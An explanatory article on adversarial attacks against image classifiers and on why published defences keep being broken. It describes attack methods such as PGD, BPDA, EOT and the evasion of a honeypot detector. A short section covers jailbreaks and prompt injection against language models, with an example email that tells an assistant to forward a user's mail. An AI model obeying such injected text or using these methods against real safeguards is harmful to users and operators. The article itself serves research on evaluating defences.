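# Why defences against adversarial attacks on machine learning go out of date, and the expertise needed to keep them current

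## Attacks, defences and what it means for a defence to be broken

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by hand. The resulting model may sort photographs by what they show, emails into spam and ordinary mail, or files into malicious and harmless ones. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make such a model get things wrong, and what its owner can do about it. The problem predates the current wave of AI. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned spam filter could be used to find which words to add to a junk email so that another filter would let it through. Much of the research since then has been on image classifiers, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

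### One altered picture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a change too small to see could switch a network's answer. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern of noise changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

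The noise moved each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the network's internal scale, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Researchers call a limit of this kind a max-norm limit. If $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) the budget, the rule is

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon ,$$

so no single pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The rule puts no limit on how many pixels change, and an attacker will normally change nearly all of them.

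According to Goodfellow and his co-authors, that freedom is why such a small budget is enough. The simplest kind of model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every one of $n$ pixel values by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100,000 pixel values, the total moves by a thousand times the average weight, though nobody can see the change to the image. Random noise of the same size barely moves the total, because the increases and decreases cancel. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness. Other explanations exist, and nothing below depends on which is right.

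### Following the gradient

In a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find the right direction, because it cannot be read off the weights. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the picture gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel increases the loss. Developers use the same calculation to train a model, but the attacker changes the picture instead of the weights, and does so to increase the loss rather than reduce it.

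Goodfellow and his co-authors made the panda into a gibbon with a single jump of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that this method was meant to be fast, not to find the best attack. The gradient is only reliable close to the point where the attacker computed it, so one long jump can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and checks the direction again after each:

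$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the length of a step. In words:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
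4. Wherever a pixel value has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection, written $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$.
5. Repeat from step 2. A thorough attacker also reruns the whole procedure from other random starting points and keeps the worst result.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Four steps in one direction from the original picture use up the budget, and the remaining steps search along the edge of the permitted range.

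### Robust accuracy, and why a test can only flatter it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is stricter: an input counts as right only if the model gets every allowed version of it right. Take the worst result over all allowed changes to each input, then average over the inputs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big]$$

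The term in braces is 1 when the model $f$ gives the correct label and 0 when it does not.

The average is easy to estimate from a few thousand test pictures, but the minimum is hard to find. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and with a budget of 8 each can take up to 17 values, so one picture has up to $17^{3072}$ versions. Sampling them at random is close to useless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who follows the gradient may reach that failure in twenty steps.

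Testers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still gets right. If the attack finds an altered version of an input that the model gets wrong, the model is definitely not robust on that input. If it finds none, either no such version exists or the attack was too weak to find it, and testers can't tell which. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower that bound but not raise it.

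Mądry and colleagues' results for a single defended network on CIFAR-10 make the point. Only the attack changes from row to row:

| Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An undefended copy of the network | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy, defended in the same way | 64.2% |
| One jump | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
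| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

Only the lowest row is very informative about robust accuracy, which it shows to be 45.8% or less. A tester who stopped at the second row would have called this network almost immune. A different attack in the same set of tests left accuracy at 46.8%, which does not raise the bound. Combining the two results may lower it, because the attacks can succeed on different pictures, and Carlini and colleagues advise testers to count a picture as lost if any attack in the set beats it.

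Researchers have to judge how far the true figure lies below the one in the last row. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Other published figures were plainly impossible. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart.

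Only a mathematical proof can bound robust accuracy from below. Such proofs exist for some models and small budgets.

### Threat models and what counts as a break

A claim of robustness has a definite meaning only under an agreed threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Malware authors, for instance, need a malicious file to pass as harmless and gain nothing from the opposite mistake. The changes an attacker may make also depend on the domain. A max-norm limit makes sense for pictures but not for malware, where the altered file can look completely different as long as it still does its damage. Even for pictures, Carlini and colleagues call this type of limit highly restrictive and a poor match for real attackers. They argue for using it anyway because a model that fails against tiny changes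 will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The test is therefore a reasonable minimum, but passing it does not guarantee robustness to less restricted attacks.

A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of tries. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples made on one network often fool another with a different design or different training data, so hiding a model's internals protects it less than one might expect. The 64.2% in the table comes from such a transfer attack, which lowered the target's accuracy by 23 percentage points without using its gradient.

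Security engineers decide how much knowledge to grant an attacker by following Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Modern cryptographers therefore publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to machine learning. They require that the defender can easily replace any secret the defence relies on if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input can meet both conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

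The principle also determines what a fair test looks like. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. A static evaluation runs attacks made without that knowledge. Carlini and colleagues consider static evaluations of very limited use, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences. A new defence may defeat those attacks for incidental reasons, such as gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to the attacker but leaves the model's errors in place.

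A defence is broken when an attack that stays inside the defence's own threat model drives its performance well below what its authors claimed. By this standard, a successful attack is not always a break. The network in the table fails on more than half of its pictures under attack, but Mądry and colleagues reported this themselves. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the same defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), measured 47% accuracy and did not dispute the claim. An attack outside the threat model is not a break either, such as one that changes a few pixels a lot when the defence was meant only to withstand small changes to all of them. This distinction keeps the scientific record fair, but it is of little help to someone who has deployed the defence, since real attackers need not stay within its threat model.

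### The same problem in text

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, have the same weakness when the input is text. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and these make the model act against its user's interests. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise their inbox when one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the others to a stranger.

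A jailbreaker, like the attacker in the panda example, searches for an input that produces an output the developer meant to rule out. Text has no natural $\varepsilon$, because a jailbreak need not resemble any innocent request, so there is no clear set of allowed changes over which to take the worst case. Researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. As with images, testing can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a measured success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

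Defences against all these attacks fall into a handful of families:

- Training: the developer trains the model on attacked inputs until it handles them correctly.
- Detection: a second model looks for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious inputs.
- Input cleaning: a processing step, such as removing noise from a picture, tries to strip out the attacker's change before the model receives it.
- Filters: a separate program checks the inputs or outputs of a model, typically a language model, and blocks those it rates as unsafe.
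- Proofs: the developer builds the model so that a mathematical argument can show that no change below a stated size alters its answer (a certified defence).

### Three ways for a defence to become obsolete

People call a defence "broken" or "outdated" in three quite different situations.

Sometimes a defence's claim was never true, and a better test shows it. A figure for robust accuracy describes a fixed model and a fixed set of allowed changes, so if a new attack shows the figure is wrong, it was already wrong on the day of publication. Much of the published record is of this kind. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so they cannot have picked only weak targets. They kept to each paper's own threat model, got past seven of the defences, six completely, and concluded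 that the original claims were incorrect. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen newer defences, whose authors had already attempted adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken.

In other cases the claim was true until attacks, models or data changed. This can only happen to claims about present conditions, such as that a filter catches the spam now in circulation or that no known jailbreak gets past a safeguard. Spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words. Malware authors keep changing their methods, so the files a detector scans become less like the ones it was trained on, and its accuracy drops unless someone retrains it. The defender can also cause the change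 by putting a new model behind a filter that nobody has tested with that model.

Sometimes a defence's code no longer runs. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that rebuilding the defences for the ICLR study had taken five times longer than attacking them. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI systems can break published defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 defence papers that came with code and tried to run each one. After a few hours' work on each, they could reproduce 46. Outdated software libraries were a common cause of failure, but so were missing instructions, which are not a result of age. They stress that a failure to run does not make a paper wrong. However, it makes the paper hard to check, and claims that nobody can retest stay in the literature whether or not they were true.

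## How many defences were broken, and how soon

Defensive distillation trains a neural network so that its gradients, which many attacks rely on, are extremely small. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* that the method cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. They presented the result at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, in the week of 22 May 2016. On 14 July, Carlini and Wagner posted an attack that defeated the defence.

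Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped design the defence, replied within five days. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that distillation stopped the single-jump attack that had made a model label the panda a gibbon, as well as the iterative attack from their original tests. Both attacks were older than the break, so the reply did not refute it. Carlini and Wagner followed up in August with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which presented three stronger attacks that succeeded equally well with and without distillation.

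Distillation was broken eight months after its preprint appeared in November 2015, but only seven weeks after the conference. The preprint date is the better measure of how long attackers had, since they could read the method from then on. The conference date matters more to someone choosing a defence, who may well have trusted distillation because expert reviewers had accepted it.

### Six rounds of breaks

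| Round | When the defences appeared | Date of the break | Delay | Examined | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Preprint November 2015, conference May 2016 | 14 July 2016 | 8 months from preprint, 7 weeks from conference | 1 | 1 |
| Ten detectors | Within about a year before the break | May 2017 | Up to about a year | 10 | 10 |
| ICLR 2018 defences | One preprint from around 1 November 2017; conference from 30 April 2018 | February 2018 | About 3 months from that preprint; before the conference | 9 | 7 (1 of them partly) |
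| Thirteen defences | 2018 to 2020 | February 2020 | Under two years; before the conference for five | 13 | 13 |
| SABRE | Conference in May 2024 | Public on 6 May 2024 | Two weeks before the conference | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve language-model defences | StruQ February 2024, Meta SecAlign July 2025, others in between or undated | 10 October 2025 | 20 months for StruQ, 3 for Meta SecAlign | 12 | 12 |

None of the defences with dates in the table lasted two years. Several were broken before they were presented, so people who first heard about them at the conference were learning about defences that no longer worked as claimed.

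"Fell" covers a range of outcomes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (second row), tested ten methods for spotting altered pictures. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Of the seven ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues got past, six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, and the seventh kept 55% on the easy task of reading handwritten digits. The two they did not get past both used forms of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked pictures. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reached attack success rates above 90% against most of the twelve language-model defences they tested.

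The evidence that these defences were broken is fairly strong, because anyone with the model can test the altered inputs on it. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers who proposed each of the thirteen defences. All acknowledged that the attacks worked, except those behind one defence, who did not reply.

Authors sometimes respond to an attack by changing the defence, which makes it harder to say which defences have been broken. SABRE, an image defence, was changed more than once. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it in *Sabre* at the same security conference as distillation. According to *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), they answered Carlini's first attack with a modified defence. He broke that too and sent them the new attack about six weeks before making it public. They supplied another version in late May,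 and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reports that it also dropped to 0% accuracy under attack. The table counts SABRE once, though Carlini broke three versions of it.

### Two and a half hours

The delays in the table are mostly time in which nobody published an attack, so they are a poor measure of how hard the attacks were. A screen recording that Carlini made in 2020 gives a better idea of the effort. It shows him breaking a defence due to appear at CCS, another leading security conference.

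That defence, by Shawn Shan and colleagues, plants a honeypot in a network. The developer trains the network to make a predictable mistake whenever a picture contains a certain pattern. The mistake is easy to find by following the gradient, so ordinary attacks tend to find it and leave a recognisable trace in the network's internal activity. A detector rejects any picture whose trace is too close to the known one, called the signature.

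Shan and colleagues measured their detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attacked picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest attack they had designed to evade the detector, even with a budget 6.3 times larger.

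Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, kept to the original budget and began with the plainest approach available. He searched for a change $\delta$ to the picture $x$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(h(x+\delta),\,\phi\big)$$

The left-hand term is the usual loss of the network $f$. The right-hand term measures how closely the network's internal activity $h$ resembles the signature $\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. A hundred steps of gradient descent reduced the AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

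Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. Tuning is one possible reason. Carlini found $\lambda = 5$ too small and $\lambda = 10$ too large, and settled on 8.

He then removed the need to balance the two goals:

1. If the network already misreads the picture, take a step that makes the picture less suspicious to the detector.
2. If the network still reads it correctly, take a step towards a mistake, after removing the part of the step that would make the picture more suspicious.
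3. After either step, bring the picture back within the budget, and repeat.

The AUC fell to 0.02, so the detector almost always rated attacked pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. It caught none of the attacked pictures when set to raise a false alarm on one clean picture in ten. Hiding the signature did not help, because an attacker can estimate the signature by averaging the traces that ordinary attacks leave.

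The work took two and a half hours from opening the code to the final break. Carlini called this "not an atypical amount of time" and wrote that the attacks on the thirteen defences had taken similarly long. One recording of a very experienced attacker is weak evidence of how long others would need, and he had a head start because Shan and colleagues had given him their code. They also added randomness and further layers to the defence before the conference. Carlini did not test this amended version, so he called his result a partial break.

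If an expert typically needs a few hours to break a defence, one that stands for a year has probably gone unexamined for most of that time. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen at once. A weak defence may therefore stand for months until someone has collected enough others to include with it in a paper.

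Few people do this work. Carlini is an author of every attack in the table, so the delays shown there depend partly on how one small group of researchers spent its time. In his 2024 post, he estimated that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defences, and found it strange that dozens were not racing to do so. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one at a top security conference before he did.

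### Who chose the targets

Across the whole table, attackers broke 44 of the 46 defences they examined, or 96%. This is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate of defences in general, because the attackers chose which ones to examine.

SABRE is the clearest case of skewed selection. Carlini attacked it because its paper reported figures that could not be right, so the attack was likely to succeed from the start. The selection of the thirteen defences is less obviously skewed. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says only that he and his co-authors picked ones that "looked interesting". In the paper on the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues say they chose defences that had been accepted at a major machine learning conference and that each illustrated a distinct idea. They reported every defence they had selected, so they did not quietly drop any that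 survived. Nasr and colleagues chose defences to cover a wide range of techniques.

Choosing for variety also biases the count. Where two defences rested on the same idea, Tramèr and colleagues examined only one, which leaves out both repeated failures and repeated successes. Researchers have published dozens of variants of adversarial training, the approach behind both defences that survived at ICLR 2018, but a selection with one defence per idea includes at most one of them. The share of ideas that fail may therefore be higher than the share of papers that fail.

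Two rounds come closer to a fair sample. Carlini and Wagner tested the first seven papers to propose detectors, regardless of quality, and broke all ten methods in them. Athalye and colleagues left out only three of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and broke seven of the nine they tested, or six of eight excluding a paper that did not present its detection method as a defence. The best available estimate is that about three quarters of defences that pass expert review can be broken, but this rests on one conference in one year, and a difference of one or two papers would change it considerably.

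It is also hard to tell whether defences improved over time. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of papers in which researchers tested their own defence with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke all thirteen defences they targeted. In his 2020 post, Carlini concluded that people were at least trying to attack their own work, but admitted that he had no answer to the question in the post's title.

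### How many defences there are to break

Calculating a true failure rate would require a count of all published defences. In the same post, Carlini estimated that between fifty and a hundred defences were submitted to each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. Reviewers rejected many of them, and some authors will have submitted the same defence more than once, so adding up these figures would not give that count.

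The AutoAdvExBench collection comes closest to a full count of published defences. To build it, Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers posted over ten years on the field's main preprint server. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence. They told the model to include doubtful cases, so an unknown number of the 1,652 do not propose a defence.

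They kept only the papers that linked to code, then checked by hand which ones were defences and differed enough from each other, leaving 211 defences. More than this must have been published, because the filtering removed papers without code and most variants of adversarial training.

Only 46 of the 211 papers had code that still ran. This does not count against the other 165, but their defences rarely appear in the record of breaks, because an attacker would have to rebuild them first and will more likely choose something that runs. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had code available, either publicly or on request. Authors who release working code are therefore more likely to see their defences publicly broken.

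Carlini and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples to be ineffective. The five attack papers they cite do not include the ICLR 2018 study or the attack on SABRE, and including those would bring the total to about forty. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve more defences, these for language models, including Google's commercial filter, Model Armor. Some breaks are never counted. By May 2024, Carlini alone had broken about a dozen defences that nobody had formally published, in addition to more than thirty published ones.

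Forty is much smaller than 211 or 1,652. The two sets overlap only partly, so dividing one count by the other would not give a failure rate. For most published defences, these counts include no result from an outside attacker. Defences that experts examined closely have usually failed, but someone considering one of the others often has no independent test of it.

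## Defences that hide the gradient from the attacker

Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons why a defence looks strong in its own paper. The attack used in the test stalls, but an attacker who searches differently still finds pictures that fool the model. Gradient masking explains seven of the nine ICLR 2018 results that Athalye and colleagues examined, and researchers were still finding new cases in 2025.

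### How distillation produced its tiny gradients

Papernot and colleagues started from a reasonable idea. If a network's gradients are small, a small change to the picture should barely affect the output, so the network should be hard to fool. They controlled the gradients through the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, the probability of class $i$ is

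$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation uses it like this:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the network on the training pictures and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the plain labels, at the same temperature.
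4. Put the second network into use with the temperature set back to 1.

At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. The attack's success rate on that dataset fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Papernot and colleagues believed that training had made the network less sensitive and that resetting the temperature would not undo this, but they wrote that the point needed further formal analysis.

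The tiny gradients came from resetting the temperature to 1 after training. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network whose logits are divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger. They measured an average logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. After the reset, these larger logits are no longer scaled down.

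Suppose the highest logit would normally exceed the second highest by 5. The second class's probability is then $e^{-5}$ times the first's, or a bit under 1%. If the gap is 500 instead, the ratio is $e^{-500}$, about $10^{-217}$. These programs usually calculate with 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything so small, so the probability rounds to zero and the gradient becomes zero too.

Multiplying all the logits by the same large positive number does not change which one is largest, so it corrects none of the network's mistakes. It only makes the output flat around almost every picture, with a sudden jump at the boundary between classes. An attacker cannot use the gradient in the flat region to find that boundary.

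Carlini and Wagner's main repair was to divide the logits by $T$ again when computing the gradient:

$$\hat F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z(x)/T\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ stands for all the logits together. With this and two smaller changes to an existing attack, they turned handwritten digits into a wrong digit of their choice 96.4% of the time, altering 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. They warned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no reason to think distillation helped.

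In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner switched to a different loss, computed from the logits before the softmax can flatten them, and their attack succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ did not make the single-step attack that Papernot and McDaniel had cited in the defence's favour work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The following year, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method, linked the problem to gradient masking, and proposed a revised version.

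The same fault can appear in networks with no added defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained to read marks on voting papers, two of which gave gradients of zero under attack. Ordinary training had made these two so confident that they often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, which affects the gradient calculation in the same way as distillation. Using a modified loss in the attack avoided the problem.

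That loss was adapted from one in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, now a standard automated set of attacks. It divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change it. In 49 tests of published defences, an attack using this loss brought accuracy below the reported figure 45 times. The same attack with the usual loss did so 21 times, and in the worst case left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack did.

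### Shattered gradients

Distillation masks the gradient through what the network learns. In other defences the design itself masks it, and Athalye and colleagues coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for this. The simplest kind is a shattered gradient, where some step in the defence has no usable slope.

Rounding the input is an example. A classifier might take a single number $x$, round it to the nearest 0.1, and answer "yes" if the result exceeds 0.45. An attacker who can change $x$ by up to 0.1 wants to turn the "yes" at $x = 0.52$ into a "no".

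The score is $s = g(x) - 0.45$, where $g(x)$ is the rounded value, and a positive score means "yes". An input of 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so its score is 0.05. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is the slope of the subtraction, which is 1, times the slope of the rounding. The graph of the rounding is a staircase, and 0.52 lies on the flat part of a step, so the slope of the rounding there is 0 and the gradient is $1 \times 0 = 0$. Projected gradient descent moves the input by the step length times the sign of the gradient, which is also 0. The attack can therefore run for a thousand steps without leaving 0.52, and the tester will record the input as robust.

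The attacker instead treats the slope of the rounding as 1. The gradient becomes $1 \times 1 = 1$, so lowering $x$ lowers the score. Lowering $x$ by 0.1 gives $x = 0.42$. The real classifier rounds this to 0.4, the score is $-0.05$, and the answer changes to "no".

Any value just below 0.45 would have worked. The classifier switches at 0.45, the same point where it would switch without rounding, so the defence has changed only the slope.

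Athalye and colleagues call this trick Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defence cleans each picture with a step $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$, and the cleaned picture looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker approximates the gradient at a picture $\hat x$ as

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

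The attacker runs the cleaning step as normal, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and applies it to the original as if no cleaning had taken place. If the cleaning step changes the picture a lot, the attacker needs a substitute that imitates the step more closely and has a usable gradient. Either way, the attacker uses the real step to compute the output and the substitute only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute for both was far less effective, and useless against one defence. Because the substitute makes each gradient slightly wrong, the attack usually needs more iterations.

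Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, works much like the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers knew that ordinary gradient descent could not handle such inputs, so they built a special attack. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy under that attack was 80%. Pictures made to fool a different network lowered it to 67%. This should have been a warning that the special attack was too weak, since an attacker with full access to the defended network should do at least as well as one without it.

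Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce the combined defence's accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They explain that the designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Randomised gradients

Some defences change the input or the network at random each time they run. One of the ICLR 2018 papers proposed enlarging pictures slightly, by a random amount, and padding them with blank pixels at random positions. A tester who computes the gradient gets the correct gradient for one random draw. The defence makes a new draw the next time it runs, so a change tuned to the earlier draw often fails, and the tester may conclude that the randomness protects the model.

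An attacker looks for a change that works on average over the draws. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from the set $T$ of possible ones, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which a handful of samples can estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over several random samples at each step. Ten samples per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its original evaluation took only a single step along one random gradient.

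The resizing defence allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger share of them as computationally impossible. But expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't need to try them all, because a modest sample at each step gives roughly the right direction. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

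### Gradients that vanish or explode

A third group of defences cleans the picture by repeating a calculation many times. To get the gradient, the attacker has to multiply the slopes of all the steps, and the product can become too small or too large to use in an attack. With 500 steps, it is about $10^{-23}$ if each slope is 0.9 and about $5 \times 10^{20}$ if each is 1.1.

PixelDefend, a defence of this type, uses an image-generating model to move each picture towards the most probable nearby one. Its designers ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided this long calculation by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

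Against Defense-GAN they also tried a different approach. Defense-GAN has a generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit, and it replaces each input with the closest picture the generator can make. So the attacker searches only among pictures that the generator can make, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged:

$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

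The left-hand term keeps the result close to the original picture $x$. The other term, weighted by $c$, pushes the classifier towards a mistake. The gradient now passes through the generator once instead of through the whole search. Athalye and colleagues call this method reparameterisation because the attacker changes $z$ instead of the pixels.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest picture it can find among those its generator can produce. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports adversarial examples for every digit among the generator's pictures, but the real Defense-GAN resisted them because its imperfect search shifted the altered digits away from where the attack had put them. BPDA, which approximates the hidden gradient, succeeded against the real defence 45% of the time. Defense-GAN's resistance therefore came partly from errors in its search.

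### Claimed and measured accuracy

The table compares the claims of the ICLR 2018 papers with what Athalye and colleagues measured. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The CIFAR-10 results all allow each pixel to change by about 8 steps out of 256, except the result for cascade adversarial training, which allows about 4.

| Defence | What hides the gradient | Pictures | Claimed accuracy under attack | Measured |
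|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattering | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | Shattering | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as compression and rebuilding from patches | Shattering and randomness | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattering | CIFAR-10 | None, but its designers' own attack never got through | 5% |
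| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | Tested with a single jump only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradients | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing gradients | Handwritten digits | Over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

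The detector measures how far a picture lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. Its designers had attacked it by following the gradient of that distance, which is a poor guide because the set of nearest neighbours changes as the picture is altered. Athalye and colleagues beat the detector without any special technique. They ignored it and made pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector classified 97% of these pictures as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

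### Ensemble everything everywhere

The problem was well known by 2020, but it persisted. Carlini wrote that the thirteen defences he and his co-authors broke that year had often failed in the same way as those of 2018, even though the papers proposing them argued at length that their results did not come from gradient masking.

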